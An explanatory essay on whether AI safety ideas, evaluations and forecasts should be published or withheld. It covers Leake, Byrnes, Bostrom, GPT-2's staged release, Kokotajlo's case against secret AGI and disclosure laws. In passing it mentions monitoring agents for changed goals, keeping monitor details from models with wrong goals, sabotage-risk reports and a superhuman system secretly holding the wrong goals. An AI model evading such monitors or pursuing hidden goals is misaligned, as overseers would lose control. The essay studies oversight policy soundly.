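In May 2024, safety researcher Tamsin Leake argued that almost any idea or result about AI could do harm if it spread. She wanted alignment researchers to share their ideas and results only in private with colleagues they trust, or to keep them to themselves if they have no such colleagues. In public, she preferred that they help people reason better or help capability researchers see the danger in their work.

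Leake's test for any publication is whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. A paper that helps alignment a little can still fail if it helps capabilities more, because alignment researchers need to succeed before someone builds a superintelligence. Suppose, as an invented example, that builders need 10 more years and alignment researchers need 12. A paper that shortens those times to 9 and 11.5 years helps both groups, but alignment would arrive two and a half years late instead of two. Leake thinks most papers are like this, for several reasons that her critics answered one by one.

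Her first reason is that many more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have far more money and equipment, so most people who can use a public result are builders. For example, if researchers publish a way to understand what happens inside a model, she expects OpenAI to use it to advance faster towards disaster.

But the same imbalance can be an argument for publishing. Suppose builders outnumber safety researchers ten to one and the two groups are equally talented. Even if every safety researcher switched to building, the builders' work would go only about 10 percent faster, and safety papers that help builders by accident should speed it up by less than that. In the invented example, losing the full 10 percent would lengthen the builders' work from 10 years to 11. If silence also halved the speed of alignment research, that work would take 24 years instead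 of 12 and finish 13 years after the builders did. Silence would help only if it added less than a year to the alignment work.

This reply answers Leake's argument because it compares the effects on both groups, as her test requires. It assumes that silence would substantially slow alignment research, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. It also assumes that safety researchers' ideas are not unusually valuable to builders, though some people think reinforcement learning from human feedback was an exception.

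Leake's second reason is that alignment takes more sequential time than building AI does. A company can often finish a product sooner by hiring more engineers, but a theory that builds on another theory has to wait for it. Soares had also thought that researchers could resolve some confusions only after resolving others. If this is right, alignment researchers cannot easily make up time lost to faster builders. But the extra time gained by keeping ideas private helps only if researchers use it well, and the sequence gets longer when each group has to discover the earlier theory for itself. How much this weakens Leake's argument depends on how well private sharing could replace publication.

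Leake also thinks that almost no result helps only alignment. A few mistakes can turn a plan for an aligned system into a plan for an unaligned one, and a method that makes AI more helpful will help whoever uses it. Critics answered that ideas which greatly improve capabilities are rare and hard to recognise. Machine learning researchers have far more proposals than they can try, so the valuable knowledge is which ones work. They ignore most proposals unless the proposer has strong experimental evidence or a reputation for being right.

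That reply makes the expected harm smaller but doesn't rule it out. Leake could agree that 99 papers in 100 are useless to builders and still worry about the hundredth. The reply does help identify which research is risky. A passing remark about how a model might be improved will probably have no effect, but a researcher who tests the idea and shows that it makes training cheaper has done the part that builders find hard. Even some of Leake's critics would want her to think twice before publishing that result.

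Leake made an exception for research on what goals an AI system should have. She thought this was usually good to publish, unlike research on how to give a system those goals, but warned that a sufficiently irresponsible company could misuse even research on what the goals should be.

She also suggested that alignment researchers have less need of other people's ideas. If people who care about alignment tend to think more clearly, they may already have more of the insights they need than builders do. This is probably the weakest step in her argument. Builders can measure whether a change to a model has improved its predictions, but a researcher with a theory of how models might learn to deceive people often has no comparable test, and so relies more on colleagues to point out mistakes. The same open discussion may therefore help alignment more than capabilities, which directly answers Leake's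 test.

Leake's last reason is that small harms add up. An idea that is already public can still spread further, and if it has reached 85 percent of its possible influence, she would not want to help it reach 87 percent. Critics correctly pointed out that nobody could discuss AI if no harm were acceptable, but Leake's test allows some harm if the benefit to alignment is greater. A better objection is that small benefits also add up. Adding many papers together cannot settle the question until someone knows whether the typical paper does more good than harm.

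Secrecy could also damage the judgement that the test requires. People who are afraid to mention ideas about AI may become afraid to think about them, and alignment work requires that thinking. Soares reported that privacy instead made people at MIRI less inhibited. Both effects could be real. MIRI's researchers had colleagues who could develop or reject their ideas. Leake admitted that no infrastructure existed for private sharing, so an independent researcher who followed her advice would often have no one to talk to.

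Much of the disagreement depends on whether current alignment research is any good. If it is worthless, even slight help to AI builders makes it harmful, but then researchers should stop doing it rather than hide it. If it is valuable, it probably helps alignment more than capabilities in most cases, because people usually make more progress on the problem they are working on than on a related one. Leake's argument works only if the research is worth continuing but more useful to builders than to other alignment researchers. This may be true of some work, such as studies of why current models fail, but it is hard to believe of the whole field.

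In the discussion that followed, Leake described her aim more modestly. She thought many people published by default without considering the harm, and she wanted them to consider it. No one who replied gave a reason against considering it.

### Byrnes's rule of waiting

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, follows a narrower rule. He does not publish an idea that, if true, would be both important and something people would have to discover while building advanced AI. He can still think about it privately, and once someone else publishes it, he can openly discuss the safety research that depends on it.

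Byrnes waits for someone else to publish an idea, whereas other researchers publish because someone else soon will. There is a good reason to think he is right. If nobody can build advanced AI without the idea, delaying its discovery may also delay advanced AI. Researchers would then still have about as much time to study the idea's consequences, and more time for other safety work. This reasoning fails if builders are waiting for something else, such as more chips. In that case, advanced AI would arrive on the same date, and secrecy would leave researchers less time to study the consequences.

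A hypothetical case shows how the two rules differ. A safety researcher discovers that AI agents lose track of their instructions during long tasks because the part of the model that stores the instructions gradually fills up with other material. Her method for reading that part can also reveal when an agent has started to pursue a different goal. Developers could use her diagnosis to build agents that work for longer, and safety researchers could use her method to monitor agents.

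Under Leake's test, the researcher compares how much publishing would help builders with how much it would help people working on monitoring. If it would save the builders three months and the people working on monitoring two, she should keep the paper private. If the builders had almost solved the problem and would save only one month, she should publish. She has to guess both numbers, and Leake would advise her to expect the builders to gain more.

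Byrnes's rule instead starts with whether builders will have to find this out anyway. They can hardly make agents reliable on long tasks without correcting the fault, so under the rule she should wait before publishing the diagnosis. They could build such agents without being able to detect a changed goal, so the rule does not require her to withhold the monitoring method. She would weigh the method's benefits and harms separately, as Byrnes does with most of his work. If readers could work out the diagnosis from the method, she would have to decide about both together. Byrnes finds these decisions stressful and does not expect to learn whether he made them correctly.

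Suppose that a company discovers the idea and starts selling agents without the fault, but nobody publishes how the fix works. Withholding the idea no longer slows that company down, although publishing it would still help competitors. Safety researchers outside the company could wait years for an explanation that never comes. Byrnes's rule was easier to follow when the leading companies published their methods.

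The duty to keep ideas private can also apply to ideas heard from other people. In the discussion of *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, one reader proposed that this duty should last only as long as the listener would have taken to find the idea alone. Someone who would have found it a week later would have to keep it secret for a week. That limit would be fair if people could estimate the time honestly, but someone who wants to publish has a motive to underestimate it.

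### What secrecy costs researchers outside the companies

The leading companies do not tell outside researchers how the newest models work, and other safety groups may not share what they have already tried.

The first kind can make their results out of date. An outsider may spend a year learning to interpret an older model without knowing whether the findings apply to newer ones. This may not matter much, since many basic questions remain open even for small models. But Anthropic found that a fairly minor change to a model's design, the use of softmax linear units, significantly affected how easily people could interpret it. If a company made a similar change without announcing it, outsiders might not know that their methods had stopped working.

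Keeping results private leads to duplicated work. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI kept a result private, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. Unpublished failures are probably an even greater loss. MIRI announced in 2020 that its main project had not worked, but described it only in general terms. Someone with a similar plan could not have learned from the announcement whether MIRI had already tried it or where it went wrong.

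People who do not know what others have done also tend to overestimate how new their own ideas are. A researcher may decide not to test or share an idea because it seems dangerously powerful. Someone who builds AI systems might have told her that three groups had tried it without success. Since she never finds out, she goes on believing her ideas are dangerous and keeps the next one secret too.

Privacy also makes things harder for newcomers, who need public work to show what they can do. Academics and doctoral students have to publish for their careers, so a private field would lose most of them. It would also lose some influence on governments, because academic support has been important to them.

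Safety groups could reduce these problems by setting up a shared private forum. Independent researchers could join by signing a confidentiality agreement, without becoming employees. They could then see which projects others had started, and either offer to help or choose a different project. The forum's operators could record who opened each paper and suspend anyone who opened suspiciously many, though a reader could still copy papers with screenshots.

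The members would also need to agree on what to keep secret. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* points out that people have very different views of how AI might become dangerous, and that a view most people reject may turn out to be right. If every member could pass on whatever seemed harmless to them, the dangerous ideas would eventually leak, or members would share only with people who already agreed with them. A small forum could prevent leaks more easily, but its members would miss much of the criticism from people who think differently.

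## The case for sharing some kinds of information and withholding others

Christiano's case for openness and MIRI's case for privacy mostly concern different kinds of information, so someone could accept much of both. The middle position does so and also considers who will receive the information. Safety researchers already disagreed about this when Krakovna (2016) discussed in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

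### Different effects of different kinds of openness

Much of the theory behind this position comes from Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom judged each kind of openness by its effect on what he called the control problem (essentially alignment) and on the political problem of ensuring that the people who control advanced AI use it for the common good.

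Bostrom worried more about how close the race would be at the end than about the speed of AI progress. He expected slightly more openness to have only a modest effect on speed. But if every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and nobody has a long lead. If a finished system needs six more months of safety work, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still come first, but one with a month's lead would fall behind less careful rivals. A developer with a short lead would also lose it by using a safety method that made its system much slower. For these reasons, Bostrom thought openness about science and source code could increase existential risk.

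He thought openness about safety methods was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may help safety more than they help capabilities, because developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe a system is than about what it can do. Developers find out at once when a system fails at a task. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

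Openness about capabilities helps governments and other outsiders prepare, but it may also intensify the race. Bostrom pointed out that outsiders can prepare without a project's code if they know what its systems can do and what it plans to do next. This is probably the best argument for sharing some kinds of information and withholding others, since society can get much of the benefit of openness without the most dangerous part.

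The right policy may also change over time. Bostrom thought that a project could safely publish its science while advanced AI was far off, because the information would spread before the final stage anyway. The project could become secretive later, so nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom was writing when Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly published their latest work. If advanced AI is now only a few years away, his argument for early openness no longer applies to the leading companies' newest methods.

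His conclusions also depend on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, and advanced AI might greatly reduce that share. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has more reason to want faster progress than someone who gives equal weight to future generations.

Shevlane and Dafoe add that the parts of a publication help different people. A publication may include an insight, code and a model's weights, the numbers the model learned during training. The insight helps highly skilled researchers who could not quite have found it themselves. The code helps less skilled people, who, unlike experts, could not rebuild it from the paper. The weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

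Publishing how to make a weapon does little for defenders if the knowledge does not help them stop it. A design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop relying on voices to recognise each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. But they leave out the wider benefits of science, so some of that research may still be worth publishing.

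### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried selective publication in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. As *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains, OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights), along with the training data and training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam or abuse.

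OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce its work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it released a 345-million-parameter version and shared larger ones, including the full model, with partners who worked on AI and security. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

Others caught up within about six months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had publicly released a model of the size OpenAI was withholding. Soon afterwards, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released one to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's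 strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate.

The students had to build their own version of the missing training data, which they called OpenWebText and made public. In April 2023, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). OpenAI had prompted the students to create a free substitute by withholding its data, although someone might have built one anyway.

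OpenAI had already published what skilled groups needed most. It described GPT-2 as a directly scaled-up version of its previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. A group with enough money and engineers could follow that description. Withholding the weights delayed people without those resources, but only until a more skilled group released its own model's weights. The same policy might work for longer today, because far fewer groups can afford to train a leading model.

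The delay gave OpenAI's partners time to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little danger. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

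The model's writing was harder to detect than some people had hoped. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but had estimated that a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. Suppose a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both human and machine writing, and it checks a million articles, 10,000 of them written by machines. It would correctly flag 9,500 articles and wrongly flag 49,500. OpenAI released its detector to help researchers, but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to learn how to avoid detection.

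By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That does not settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable for criminals to bother with, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat. Some researchers thought the delay was a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital rights group EFF warned that the delay threatened the field's culture of open publication, and wanted OpenAI at least to give academic researchers full access. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later defended the full release of his own team's model by arguing that the dangers were a reason for openness, as Shevlane and Dafoe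 recount.

GPT-2's main risks were spam and propaganda, so its delayed release is better evidence about how long a technical secret lasts than about whether keeping one reduces existential risk.

### Four levels of disclosure for one evaluation

An organisation that tests language model agents has similar choices. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 20 tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a practice server and using it to copy a file, and the agent completes nine. The evaluator could release the score, the task descriptions, transcripts of the agent's work or the agent's design.

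The score mostly helps officials and executives, who learn that an AI agent can carry out some of these attacks. Developers learn how they compare with a rival, which may make them work faster, but they do not learn how to improve. The score is also hard to interpret by itself. If the evaluator spent only an afternoon building the agent, a determined attacker with the same model might complete 15 tasks.

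Publishing descriptions of the tasks lets outsiders judge whether they resemble real attacks, and lets other evaluators try them on different models. But it also gives developers a target to train for. Developers may also train on the tasks by accident, if the descriptions end up in the text they collect from the internet, and later scores would then overstate their models' abilities. The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing two of the tasks and keeping the other 18 private.

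Transcripts record each step the agent took, so safety researchers can see whether it failed to find the flaw or found it and then forgot which file to copy. The forgetting is probably easy to correct, so an agent that failed in this way is closer to being dangerous than its score suggests. But a developer who reads the transcript also learns what to correct. The leading companies have plenty of transcripts of their own agents, so competent developers who are behind them would gain most. Criminals would gain too if the attack worked on real servers.

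Sharing the agent's design, including its code, would let other evaluators check the result exactly. It would also let people who could not have built the agent run it, and it would give developers a method already shown to work.

Someone taking the middle position would probably publish the score, a few sample tasks and a statement of how much effort went into the agent. The transcripts could go to the model's developer, a government institute and a few other evaluators. Only people who needed to repeat the test would get the design. This would partly answer thezvi's complaint about the ARC Evals report, because an outside evaluator could read the transcripts and, without releasing them, publish a judgement on whether the failures were due to the models or the testers.

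Even a limited release can reveal more than the evaluator intends, as ARC Evals found with Auto-GPT. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that when researchers publish a result without code, other people often make it easier to use.

In 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, kept its complete transcripts and most detailed findings private. In 2026, it published a report on the risks from models that companies were using internally, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as the first such assessment across companies. Anthropic also gave METR internal documents and answered its questions for a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR has thus become one of the trusted readers that a policy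 of selective disclosure needs.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Outside evaluators can study only the models that companies let them see. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worried that companies would hide the most important ones. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he argued against secretly developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

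Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for about three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. Meanwhile, he expected the companies to use AGI to automate their research and build more powerful systems.

Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was that this group would believe a superhuman system was safe when it actually had the wrong goals. If the system did obey them, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else and might be tempted to keep it.

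He had previously opposed openness for much the same reason as Bostrom, thinking it would create a close race that a careless developer might win. He changed his mind when he came to believe that developers would race almost as hard whatever their rivals announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project's work on the first atomic bombs, even though that work was kept secret from Congress.

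Kokotajlo's compromise would keep a model's weights private but make its capabilities public. Once a company's systems reached a stated score, it would publish its best internal results. It would let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under close monitoring. It would also publish a safety case, a documented argument that its systems will not endanger people, and allow employees to criticise it without asking permission. He was not confident about these policies and accepted that they would let some dangerous people learn things sooner.

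He estimated that they would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand researchers are about 330 times as many as a team of 30, but most would have other work. If each did a tenth as much as a full-time insider, together they would do about 33 times as much work as the team. That would still be a large gain if their access was good enough for useful research.

Critics objected that the comparison with the Soviet Union does not apply to rival American companies, which probably spy on each other less effectively. Published results would show those companies which research directions were working and help them attract investment. They could also train their own models on a better model's answers (distillation). Access might also let outsiders misuse the model, although a company could limit each researcher's use and have people check a small sample of the conversations.

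One reply was that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but weaker reasons against a rule requiring all companies to disclose. A company that publishes its results alone helps its competitors and learns nothing in return, but under a common rule it would learn about them too. The industry and its investors may also already know roughly what is happening, while the public has no credible source and can dismiss reports of rapid progress as hype.

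A common rule would remove much of the disadvantage for an individual company, but it could still speed up the whole field. In his economic analysis, Bostrom concluded that one developer's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress, but that a rule requiring openness from everyone might speed it up or slow it down, because companies may invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves. Kokotajlo's plan would probably deter investment only weakly, because it would reveal results more than methods.

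A disclosure rule could also have uneven effects. If companies that take safety seriously tend to guard their secrets better, they would lose more from equal disclosure than careless companies whose secrets already leak. The rule also would not bind developers in countries that did not adopt it. Kokotajlo's plan looks strongest if developers are already racing as hard as they can, because disclosure could then do little to speed them up.

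### Reporting on models used inside companies

Charnock and colleagues have worked out in more detail what companies could disclose about the models they use for their own research and operations. They propose 15 questions about these models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. These include how an internal model differs from the public ones, how long it works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would report whenever their use of these models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

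A company could publish how it trains its models to behave and say that it monitors them, but give details of the monitoring only to auditors and regulators. If those details were public, attackers or a model with the wrong goals could learn how to avoid the monitoring. The share of its computing power that a company devotes to internal models might also have to stay private, because competitors who saw it rise could speed up their own automated research. Companies already publish some related figures on how much AI helps their researchers.

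People with private access can find problems that a public summary would not reveal. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He could hardly have found them by reading a statement that Anthropic monitors its agents. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to publish can also discourage companies from looking closely at themselves, because they would have to reveal whatever they found.

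The law already requires some disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that an internal model will evade oversight. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require confidential quarterly summaries.

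Developers of general-purpose AI can sign a European Union code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they describe how they have used a model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days.

Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose or make public. SB 53 also does not require an outside evaluation, so a company could understate the risks and no one could check. Charnock and colleagues think that companies have little incentive to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can later use against them. This argument holds only if someone eventually discovers the truth, which may be difficult for a model that never leaves the company.

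### Who decides what to withhold

Companies mostly decide for themselves what is too dangerous to publish, and Charnock and colleagues would let them continue until the risks of disclosure are clearer. This creates a conflict of interest, because a company can easily describe an embarrassing fact as a dangerous one. Companies also lack common standards for releasing model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries.

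*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different kinds of information with different groups. Only governments would learn about training methods and planned training runs, which would keep companies' most valuable technical secrets from competitors. Information about test results, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which would give them a reason to join.

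Some information fits both categories. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment method that also made models more capable. Kolt and colleagues recognise this problem but do not offer a precise rule for solving it.

To be good recipients, governments also need to keep the information secure, understand it, have the power to act on it and use that power impartially. Kolt and colleagues think governments will need considerable time and talent to develop all these abilities. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

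Kokotajlo doubted that a government would be independent enough. He expected the White House to help a company keep AGI secret if the company's leaders warned that China might steal the technology. The president might then treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Confidential reports to the government would not prevent this, because the public would still depend on the people keeping the secret.

Other sources of information can reduce that dependence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the state protect whistleblowers, give outside evaluators legal protection and require companies to publish more about their safety practices. Having several independent sources would also help if a government stopped asking for reports. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues could cite an order by President Biden that required developers of the largest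 models to share their safety test results with the federal government. His successor had rescinded it by the time the California report came out in June 2025.

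## The case that forecasts of advanced AI are too weak to plan by

Christiano, Leake and Kokotajlo disagreed about who should see what safety researchers know, but they all assumed that this knowledge helps us predict the future. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, doubt that it helps us predict catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that the probabilities people quote are guesses and that governments should not restrict anyone's freedom because of them.

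They object to laws that rely on such forecasts, but they don't want forecasters to stop publishing, and they accept that a company may find the forecasts useful. A government that bans the open release of AI models takes something away from people who would have benefited, so it owes them an explanation they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch that the risk is 10 percent does not provide one.

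Sceptics distrust forecasts of advanced AI for three main reasons. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened before, nobody can test a forecaster's skill at predicting one, and worrying about one may draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

### No comparable past events

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates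 are so uncertain*, adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has directly observed a very large asteroid impact, but scientists can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. Their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was mostly drafted by language models and checked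 by RAND's researchers. Even a correct figure for the brain would not show whether people could control an AI system built to match it.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates of extinction risk among AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates among skilled general forecasters, even after participants spent months trying to persuade each other.

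The objection is weaker for less extreme events, and Narayanan and Kapoor forecast some of those themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. One of their reasons is that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factories first had to change their layout and working methods. They are using earlier technologies as a reference class for AI, and they can reasonably say that a company adopting AI resembles one adopting electric motors more than human extinction resembles any past event. But their prediction could still fail if AI differs from electricity in some important way, such as by helping companies to adopt it.

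### Scoring forecasters on rare events

A forecaster without a theory can still point to a good record. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, made this argument in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Numerical forecasts let people track who consistently predicts AI progress well, which they can't do with vague warnings because those can never turn out to be clearly wrong.

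Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good forecasting record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scored better.

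Let $\epsilon$ be the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. Her average disadvantage is of order $\epsilon^2$ under the logarithmic rule, a common way to score forecasts, and $\epsilon^3$ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Over $N$ forecasts, luck changes an average score by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For luck to be smaller than the disadvantage, $N$ has to be of order

$$\epsilon^{-4} \text{ (logarithmic)} \quad \text{or} \quad \epsilon^{-6} \text{ (Brier)}.$$

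With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that means a hundred million forecasts or a trillion.

These figures apply when the two people forecast different events and an evaluator compares only their overall scores. A more direct test needs far fewer events. Suppose the second forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If 1 percent had been right every time, there would have been only a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent, chance of this result, so she has probably been exaggerating. An evaluator can therefore detect exaggeration by asking about enough rare events. But the main difficulty is again the lack of events comparable to the development of advanced AI, since a forecaster who is accurate about rare floods and bankruptcies may still be wrong about AI.

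Scoring rules may also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 2 percent does best by reporting the average, about 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a reason to suspect that forecasts are inflated. But the average is the right number to use in a cost-benefit analysis, provided the two original guesses are any good.

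### The record so far

Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to trust forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a long-term panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Part of the difficulty is that tests become obsolete so quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. When the test appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90 percent. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent, and many later models scored so close together that the test was of little use for comparing them.

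Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved in both directions:

| Forecast | Earlier median or estimate | Later median or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines better than people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus: general AI | 2031 (early 2025) | 2033 (early 2026) |
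| Daniel Kokotajlo | about 2027 | about 2030 (late 2025) |

The earlier Metaculus date comes from Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI Timelines* (2025), and the other dates come from Sarma and colleagues. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in about 2070, so a two-year delay is small by comparison. By late July 2026, the site's date had moved slightly earlier again, to October 2032. When Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published its April 2026 revision, it began by reminding readers that its dates would move both earlier and later.

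It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence appears, but large revisions make planning difficult. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys a year apart. A programme to train government specialists that seemed early enough after the first survey could have seemed too late after the second.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task, although the two sound similar. Sarma and colleagues note that asking differently can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Metaculus uses narrower tests that a judge can check, which probably makes its dates earlier than those from expert surveys.

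Narayanan and Kapoor think narrow tests reveal little about AI's effects on society. One Metaculus question defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on graduate-level exams, and forecasters put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at about 95 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it had little meaning for policy. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the trial shows that neither high test scores nor users' impressions can replace measurements of real work.

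General AI has not arrived, so none of these results shows who can predict when it will. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Nobody has evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more here than skilled forecasters' knowledge of forecasting. The review places more trust in the general movement towards earlier dates than in any particular year, but the forecasts behind that movement are not fully independent, since the forecasters read each other's work.

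Forecasts can also change what they predict. The semiconductor industry treated Moore's law, an observation about the growth in the number of components on a chip, as a schedule to keep up with, which helped make it true. If investors respond to an early date for general AI by spending more, publishing that date may make it more accurate. This effect is a drawback of sharing forecasts, and it also makes them harder to score.

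### Whether distant risks distract from present harms

Someone could trust the forecasts completely and still think they get too much attention. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about extinction distracts from harms people can already observe. If so, researchers who publicise existential risk may do damage even when they don't help AI developers.

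Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

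This is good evidence that members of the public do not have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, while little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI. Some of the money spent studying capabilities might otherwise have gone to studying attackers, although they do not estimate how much. The conflict is smaller for measures such as accident reporting, which help people learn about both present and future dangers.

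### Preparing without a prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Building it means acting before a disaster to limit the damage from whatever happens. They recommend stronger protection for a free press and fair labour markets, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want software companies and others who defend against attacks to adopt AI. These measures would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly.

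They separately recommend more competition between developers, including through the open release of models. They admit that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* defended this approach against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable abilities justified extraordinary government action. The paper argues that keeping powerful AI away from the public gains at most a few months, because the basic techniques are already well known and models that anyone can download soon catch up with the best private ones. It recommends that governments use those months to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

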